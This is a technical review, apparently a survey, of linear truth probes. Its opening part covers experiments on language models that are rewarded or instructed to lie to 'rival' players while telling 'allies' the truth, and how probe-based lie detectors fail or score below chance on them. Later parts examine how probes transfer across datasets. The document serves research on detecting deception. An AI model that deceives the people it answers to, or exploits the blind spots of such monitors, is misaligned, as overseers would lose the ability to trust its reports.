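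The models in the last two rows of the table gave rivals the same answer every time, which was false about half the time because the true bit was random. The prescribed answer was still the opposite of the true bit, yet the ally-fitted probes ranked the trials mostly by truth. One plausible explanation is that the final-layer probe detects both the true bit and, more strongly, the answer the model is about to give. The signal from the answer would reverse the ranking in a model that always lies to rivals, but in a model that always gives rivals the same answer, it would add the same amount to every score, so the true bit would determine the ranking. Comparing the probe's scores with the model's actual answers on trials where it makes mistakes would test this explanation, but Jayabahu does not report that comparison.

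Probes can also score below chance on models instructed to deceive, not only on models that learned to deceive through reward. In a version of the game without letter codes, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.000 on a rewarded Llama model and at least 0.985 on an instructed one. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward training, because the instructed model lied to rivals only 73.5% of the time. Jayabahu then compared eight pairs of rewarded and instructed models from other families, all of which always lied to rivals and always told allies the truth. The probes scored 0.000 on every model.

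### Frozen and refitted probes

To compare prompts, researchers can refit a probe for each prompt or fit one probe and keep it frozen. Jayabahu did both on Llama-3.1-8B with 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals, fitting every probe on ally trials only. The frozen probe was fitted on trials with one wording, and the table shows its AUROC for truth on the rival trials of the other 14.

| | Lowest of 14 wordings | Highest | Wording with the largest gap |
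|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted for each wording | 0.080 | 1.000 | 0.080 |
| Frozen | 0.875 | 1.000 | 0.986 |

For the wording in the last column, both probes were perfectly accurate on held-out ally trials, but the refitted probe ranked the rival trials almost backwards, while the frozen probe ranked them almost perfectly. The old direction therefore still worked, and the refitted probe scored low because of the direction the refit found. The refitted scores alone would have suggested that this wording had reversed the model's representation of the bit.

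The frozen probe was also fitted only on ally trials, though, so its training data could not show that it tracked truth. It came from a wording on which an ally-fitted probe happened to rank rival trials by truth, with an AUROC of 0.998. A probe frozen from the wording that gave 0.080 might have ranked trials backwards on many of the other wordings. Jayabahu did not try freezing a probe from a different wording.

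A frozen probe can also fail where a refitted one succeeds. Jayabahu took a probe fitted on both roles in the original game and applied it to a version in which the model has to work out the bit. On the rewarded Gemma model, the frozen probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000 by layer 24. The information was still present, but the original probe's direction did not carry over to the new task.

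So neither method is right for every purpose. Refitting a probe can change its direction considerably. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested, and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.37 between directions fitted with different prompts around the same text.

The choice between frozen and refitted probes also matters for a study by Long, Fu and colleagues (*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, 2025). They asked models to judge factual statements under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions, and trained a separate probe for each instruction to predict the answer that instruction called for. Under the deceptive instruction, that answer is the reverse of the truth. On Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the probes predicted the answer with high accuracy under all three instructions.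 They infer that the models keep the factual information and change the answer in later layers, but note that probes cannot prove that the models produce their answers this way.

High accuracy under each instruction shows that truth remains decodable, since reversing the output of an accurate answer probe under the deceptive instruction gives an accurate truth probe. Truth could still have a different direction under each instruction. Long and colleagues describe a single boundary that predicts the instructed answer under all three prompts, but such a boundary would track the answer, not the truth. Freezing the probe fitted under the truthful instruction and scoring it under the deceptive one would show whether it tracks the answer or the truth.

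### A bit the model has to infer

In the main game, the prompt states the bit, so a probe may only be reading a copy that the network carried forward. Jayabahu calls this the most important limitation of the result. To address it, he replaced the stated bit with a comparison. One prompt gives queue P 74 items and queue Q 21, and defines the bit as 1 if P holds fewer items than Q, so the bit is 0. Other prompts use "more than", so a probe needs to combine which queue is larger with the direction of the rule.

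On an instructed Gemma-2-9B, probes fitted on both roles stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. At layers 8 and 16, separate probes already identified the larger quantity and the applicable rule with an AUROC of 1.000, so both were readable before their combination was. This is good evidence that the later probe does not simply copy a token from the prompt. That probe also transferred reasonably well to differently worded comparisons, with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 onwards.

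A further control shows the results a shortcut would produce. Every training prompt used the same rule, so a probe only had to detect which quantity was larger. The probe scored 1.000 by layer 8, but when the rule was reversed, it scored 0.000 at layers 16 and 20.

The experiment with the inferred bit, however, does not reproduce the main result. The instructed model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials and answered 73.3% of ally trials correctly. Training a model with rewards to deceive only rivals about an inferred bit failed in all three attempts. The probe's perfect score and the model's many wrong answers to allies come from different trials, so together they do not establish that the model has latent knowledge. Scoring the probe on the ally trials that the model got wrong would test this directly.

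### Decoding the bit and changing the answer

A model that reverses the bit for rivals must use the bit somewhere. Jayabahu tested whether the probe's direction affects that process by adding it to the activations on rival trials. On the rewarded Gemma model, the direction fitted on both roles made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation.

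The directions had larger effects on the instructed Gemma model. The table gives the lowest and highest share of truthful answers on rival trials with a true bit of 1, at layer 32, across strengths and signs of the added vector. Without an added vector, the share was 42%.

| Direction | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on ally trials | 16% | 93% |
| Fitted on both roles | 37% | 52% |

The direction that was better at detecting truth was therefore worse at changing the answer. That would make sense if the ally-fitted direction partly represents the answer the model is about to give. Its large effect is not evidence that the model uses a representation of truth, because Jayabahu added the same vector on every trial. A vector that pushes the model towards answering "1" makes its answers more truthful when the bit is 1 and less truthful when it is 0.

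Deleting the direction fitted on both roles left the rewarded model's behaviour unchanged, but a new probe could still recover the bit perfectly from what remained. As in other amnesic probing, unchanged behaviour doesn't show whether the model uses the information if that information is still recoverable. The type of probe may also contribute to the weak effects, since Jayabahu used only logistic regression. Mallen and colleagues found that difference-of-means directions changed their models' outputs far more than logistic-regression ones.

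### Without labelled deceptive examples

Fitting a probe on both roles requires rival trials whose true bits are known. These are easy to produce in a game, but Jayabahu offers no way to identify a truth probe without them. Having only rare examples is little better than having none. If the truth and the expected answer differ in 1% of cases, finding 25 cases that distinguish them requires labelling about 2,500.

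Choosing an earlier layer might help, as it did for the "Bob" models. In three training runs on Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu chose the layer where the probe was most accurate on ally trials, which was always between layers 11 and 14 of 32. At that layer, the probe's accuracy for the true bit on rival trials stayed between 86% and 100% throughout training, although the final-layer AUROC fell to 0.000.

However, the prompt stated the bit in those runs, so the middle layers may have held little more than a copy of it. Choosing a layer would not have worked for the inferred bit on Gemma. In the run where the probe fitted on both roles reached 1.000, the ally-fitted probe scored between 0.374 and 0.551 at all seven layers Jayabahu sampled. The "Bob" models also had to work out many of their answers, yet probes on their middle layers did transfer. One difference is that those models answered most Alice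 questions correctly, whereas Gemma got about a quarter of its ally trials wrong. Repeating the inferred-bit experiment on a model that reliably computes the comparison would show whether this difference explains the failure.

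## Attempts to reuse truth probes across datasets and tasks

Probes fitted on one dataset often do badly on another. This can happen even if every figure in the original paper is correct, so poor transfer does not by itself cast doubt on the original result in the way a failed replication would.

### Replications, reanalyses and transfer tests

A direct replication repeats an experiment with the same model, data and method. If it doesn't reproduce the original result, that result may have been due to chance, a bug or a choice the paper didn't report. Cooney and colleagues found such a bug, a wrongly set cutoff, when they rebuilt an earlier deception probe.

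A reanalysis repeats an experiment and adds a control. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, for example, Roger added random directions to the CCS experiments. If the control does nearly as well as the probe, the original accuracy is still correct but needs another explanation. A transfer test applies a frozen probe to new data, as Levinstein and Herrmann did with negated statements. If the probe fails, it doesn't detect truth in general, though it may be as accurate as reported on the kind of statement it was trained on.

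A brief search found no study devoted to directly replicating the original CCS paper, *The Geometry of Truth* or *Truth is Universal*. The closest is the software paper *MURANO*, which reproduced the interventions in *The Geometry of Truth* closely and its probe accuracies less closely. Bashkansky and colleagues describe parts of their work as replications, but they repeated two follow-up studies of CCS, not the original paper. A direct replication of CCS would also need many runs before a low score meant much, because EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes the method's effectiveness as highly variable across runs, datasets and models. Most published failures of truth probes are reanalyses or transfer tests.

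### Eighteen datasets on one model

In a 2024 forum post, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, mishajw re-implemented eight ways of fitting a linear probe and 18 datasets from three papers. Eight datasets came from Burns and colleagues, five from Marks and Tegmark, and five, all multiple-choice, from a paper on controlling models through their activations. The user trained one probe for each combination of method, dataset and layer, using ten layers of Llama-2-13B-chat, and tested each of the 1,440 probes on all 18 datasets.

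The post measures transfer by

recovered accuracy = A / T

where A is the frozen probe's accuracy on the target dataset and T is the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. Values above 100% count as 100%. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80%. The best one, a difference-of-means probe trained on the topics of DBpedia texts, recovered 92.8% on average.

The measure makes weak probes look better than they are because it doesn't subtract chance. If T is 90%, guessing recovers 56%, and a probe with 72% accuracy recovers 80%, though it beats chance by only 22 points and the best probe beats it by 40. If T were 62.5%, guessing would recover 80%. When a reader asked whether random probes would score well, mishajw replied that they would do poorly against the best probe for each dataset and that the values of T, which the post didn't include, had seemed sensible.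 The measure that Mallen and colleagues used for their "Bob" models avoids the problem by subtracting a floor.

Transfer worked best between datasets from the same paper, which suggests that the prompt format matters. One set of prompts ends with "The probability of the answer being plausible is", so the probe reads a token after the answer instead of the answer. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) describes a similar problem in two 8-billion-parameter models. Probes failed on slightly longer conversations in which the lie came before the end, and adding a fixed phrase to the end of every input greatly improved transfer. Such failures are mostly due to where the probe reads.

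To check whether the probes were only detecting how likely a text is, mishajw tested them on TruthfulQA, where popular misconceptions should sound likely, and concluded that 94.6% of the probes above the 80% mark detect more than likelihood. A reader objected that some of TruthfulQA's labels are outdated or debatable. Negated statements, where likelihood and truth are negatively correlated, would make a cleaner test.

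### From one training dataset to forty-one

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested whether more varied training data would help probes work across datasets. Using Llama-2-7B-chat, they first trained probes on TruthfulQA alone and tested them on eight other datasets of short answers, summaries and sentence completions. They then trained on 41 datasets from 14 other kinds of task. For the last column of the table, they also added training examples from the eight test datasets. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

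| Method | TruthfulQA to TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA to the eight | 41 datasets to the eight | 41 plus the eight, to the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.3 | 54.4 | 69.2 | 79.1 |
| Difference of means | 77.1 | 50.7 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 79.5 | 56.5 | 77.7 | 85.2 |
| Asking the model | 63.0 | 63.3 | 64.8 | 68.7 |

After training on TruthfulQA, the fine-tuned model dropped by 23 points on the other datasets, nearly as much as the logistic regression, so the simplicity of linear probes can't be the main cause of the drop. The eight datasets aren't too hard either, because the model reached 77.7% after fine-tuning on other tasks. TruthfulQA itself is the more likely cause, since a classifier that learned to recognise popular misconceptions would gain little from that on news summaries.

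Training on 41 datasets closed about 60% of the logistic regression's gap between the second and fourth columns. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the number of datasets matters more here than the number of examples in each. When Liu and colleagues applied a probe from the original model unchanged to the fine-tuned model, it scored 75.2%, compared with 69.2% on the original. Some of the remaining errors therefore probably come from the model's limited ability on the tasks rather than from the probe's direction.

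It is less clear how much of the transfer is due to truth. When a dataset had no wrong answers, Liu and colleagues mostly used GPT-4-turbo to write them, but took the right answers from the dataset. A probe could therefore transfer between tasks by detecting GPT-4-turbo's prose. This may explain why logistic regression, when its training data included examples from the test datasets, was 95.9% accurate on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which seems high for a 7-billion-parameter model checking facts. Authorship can't explain all of the transfer, because the difference-of-means probe trained on other tasks was 73.1% accurate on Story Cloze, which supplies its own wrong endings. A text-only baseline trained on the same 41 datasets would show how much authorship explains.

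The difference-of-means probe's advantage over asking the model directly also varied between models. It beat the better of two output-based baselines by 12.8 points on Mistral-7B but by only 1.2 on Llama-2-13B-chat.

### Separate directions for seven tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They had Qwen 2.5 7B and two other models answer questions from seven datasets, and trained correctness probes on the activations at the end of the answers. Probes transferred between TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which all test general factual recall. Transfer failed for most other combinations of datasets, including those with biology questions or mathematics problems.

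The paper calls two directions "near-orthogonal" if their cosine similarity is below 0.5, which means an angle of more than 60°. This definition is generous because Qwen's activations have 3,584 dimensions, in which the cosine similarity of two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√3,584, or about 0.017. A similarity of 0.2 would count as near-orthogonal despite being 12 standard deviations above zero. But noise can keep the similarity of even two probes for the same task well below 1, so the useful baseline is the similarity between probes trained on separate halves of one dataset.

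Azizian and colleagues also fitted sparse probes, which set most weights to zero. For most pairs of tasks, the nonzero weights overlapped by less than 15%. This low overlap is weak evidence of separate truth features, because sparse regression selects almost arbitrarily among dimensions that carry the same information.

Their results on held-out tasks are more convincing. A probe trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. The best weighted combination of six probes, each trained on one of the other datasets, also did substantially worse, even though the researchers used labels from the seventh dataset to set the weights. Yet a single probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than seven separate probes.

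One probe can separate right from wrong answers in several tasks even if the tasks have no direction in common. Suppose that in each of seven tasks, right and wrong answers are six standard deviations apart along a direction specific to that task, and that the seven directions are perpendicular to one another. Along the sum of these directions, the answers in each task are still 6/√7, or 2.3, standard deviations apart, for an AUROC of 0.95. On an eighth task with another perpendicular direction, the same probe has an AUROC of 0.5, so a held-out task is needed to test whether the first seven share a direction.

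The source of the answers may partly explain the disagreement with Liu and colleagues. Azizian and colleagues classified answers that the model had written, so their probes could use signs that a question was hard. There is no reason for a model to represent the obscure name that makes a trivia question hard in the same way as the many steps that make a mathematics problem hard. Liu and colleagues used right and wrong answers that the model had not written, which makes difficulty much less useful as a cue. Repeating the seven-task experiment with one right and one wrong answer to each question would test this explanation.

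### General and domain-specific directions together

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* offers a way to reconcile these findings. It proposes that models have truth directions at every level of generality, and that a probe trained on one domain learns a mixture of them. Such a probe may fail on other domains even if a general direction exists.

They built datasets for five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the statements. Two further datasets concern lying:

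- **Sycophancy.** The model changes its answer to a science question after a user who claims expertise prefers a different one.
- **Inverted expectations.** The prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements count as lies and false ones as honest.

On Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four but scored only about 0.55 on the two lying datasets. A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as the best individual probes. The researchers take this as confirmation that a general direction exists.

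The joint probe had seen examples from every domain, so it could also be a sum of specific directions, as in the calculation above. The researchers suggest this to explain why their general direction failed to steer a smaller model towards correct answers. The joint probe also can't be tracking literal truth, because a perfect truth probe would score 0 on inverted expectations. It has to score true statements higher in ordinary text and false statements higher after the dishonest prompt. For the same reason, a probe trained only on inverted expectations should score low on the five kinds of truth, and it scored about 0.28.

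The failure on sycophancy is more interesting because its labels do not reverse truth. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth (all but ethics) scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of the 70B model but only 0.62 in the chat version. The researchers infer that training a model as an assistant separates this kind of lie from other falsehoods.

They looked for domain-specific directions by repeatedly fitting a probe and removing its direction from the activations. After they removed the directions shared by all or several domains, new probes could still classify one domain accurately but scored near chance on the others. So some directions work in only one domain, but they may not represent a kind of truth. Gemini's writing habits could have left a different clue to the labels in each dataset, and the researchers list such spurious features as a limitation.

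They also replaced ordinary cosine similarity with a version that accounts for how the test activations vary:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here a is the transferred probe's direction, b is the direction of a probe trained on the test dataset, and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This measure predicted transfer AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. The close fit is not very surprising, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test items. If the probe trained on the test dataset is nearly always right, a probe whose scores closely follow its scores will be too.

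The formula shows how two probes with low cosine similarity can still give similar scores. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along another. Probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8, but their scores have a correlation of (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83. The angles that Azizian and colleagues measured therefore don't establish that their probes disagreed, although the poor transfer scores do.

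### Changing style, specialty and exam separately

Datasets such as TriviaQA and GSM8K differ in topic, wording, difficulty and where their wrong answers come from. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* varied some of these separately. It used 500 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, with one right and one wrong answer each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote them as textbook prose, a patient's message, a clinical note and colloquial text. Probes trained on the textbook versions had a mean AUROC of 0.775 on new questions in the same style, across four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

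| What changes | Mean fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Exam: MMLU's medical questions | 0.12 |
| Exam: MedMCQA, from Indian entrance exams | 0.21 |

The clinical notes and colloquial texts had six to seven times the perplexity of the original questions, so a drop of 0.10 is modest. Training on all four styles recovered about 0.06 of that drop. On 84 questions that real patients had posted online, the probes scored 0.695 and 0.680 on the two largest models but 0.606 and 0.542 on the smaller ones.

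The fall of 0.21 on MedMCQA is harder to explain. Rewriting 100 of its questions in MedQA's format barely changed the AUROC, from 0.561 to 0.559, and the researchers estimate that specialty and style together could account for at most 0.15 of the 0.21. By elimination, they suspect the way MedMCQA's items were written, especially the wrong answers. They chose each model's best layer using the same textbook questions that supplied the baseline, which probably exaggerates the falls between exams slightly.

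Question difficulty remains a possible cause of the poor transfer. If a probe trained on MedMCQA reached an AUROC of only 0.62 on other MedMCQA questions, the loss from transfer would be 0.06. The researchers note that transfer also fails in the other direction, with an AUROC of 0.607 from MedMCQA to MedQA. This doesn't rule out difficulty, because questions the model can't answer provide little signal for training a probe.

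### Separating the causes of poor transfer

Three additional probes help distinguish a confound in the training data from a missing common direction or a target dataset that is too hard. The table shows the expected results on the target dataset.

| Cause of poor transfer | Trained on the target | Trained on source and target | Trained on many other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confound in the source dataset | Good | Good | Good, if the confound varies among them |
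| No common truth direction | Good | Good | Poor |
| Target too hard for the model | Poor | Poor | Poor |

Training a probe on source and target together only rules out difficulty as the reason it fails to transfer. It can't distinguish a confound from a missing common direction, which is the weakness of the joint probe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. The test in the last column can distinguish the two, and by that test a confound explains much of the failure of Liu and colleagues' TruthfulQA probe but leaves about ten points unexplained. The results of Azizian and colleagues fit a missing common direction better, but they trained on only six datasets at a time, several of them similar, so their probes could still have relied on a confound common to all six.

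Difficulty can also vary within a domain. Poulis and colleagues found that adding only a few reasoning steps made probes transfer worse, although the subject stayed the same. Probes trained directly on their longer counting tasks also did worse, so at least part of that loss is due to difficulty.

If probes transfer in one model but fail in another on the same data, the training set alone can't explain the failure. Bao and colleagues found this contrast for negation between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and a comment under *How well do truth probes generalise?* reports that a revision of *The Geometry of Truth* found better transfer in larger Llama-2 models. But larger models also encode more facts, so each frozen probe needs to be compared with a probe trained on the target dataset in the same model.

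### When good transfer is misleading

A probe can transfer well between two datasets because they share a confound. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, probes tested across datasets had an average Matthews correlation (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) of 0.896 on city locations and 0.723 on the medical uses of drugs. If the false statements in both sets pair a city with the wrong location or a drug with the wrong use, a probe that detects close association between the paired terms would transfer just as well as one that detects truth.

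Orgad and colleagues' probes on generated answers seemed to transfer between datasets, but scores calculated from the output probabilities could match most of their performance. The probes may have transferred because they detected the model's confidence, a cue that is useful on almost any question. Lu's correctness probes likewise tracked the model's own judgement when transferred from one subject to the other.

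One remedy is to test baselines for transfer along with the probe. A text-only classifier trained on the source dataset and tested on the target shows how well visible cues transfer, and the logit margin or P(True) shows how well confidence does. If a baseline scores 0.70 on the target and the probe scores 0.72, the probe's success is almost no evidence for a common truth direction.

A baseline can miss cues that exist only in the activations, so the target dataset should also reverse the suspected confound. For example, testing a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities on negated statements about translations changes the topic and reverses the link between likelihood and truth. A high score is then evidence against both topic and likelihood as explanations. A low score could result from either change or both, so separate tests on affirmative translation statements and negated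 city statements are needed to identify the cause.
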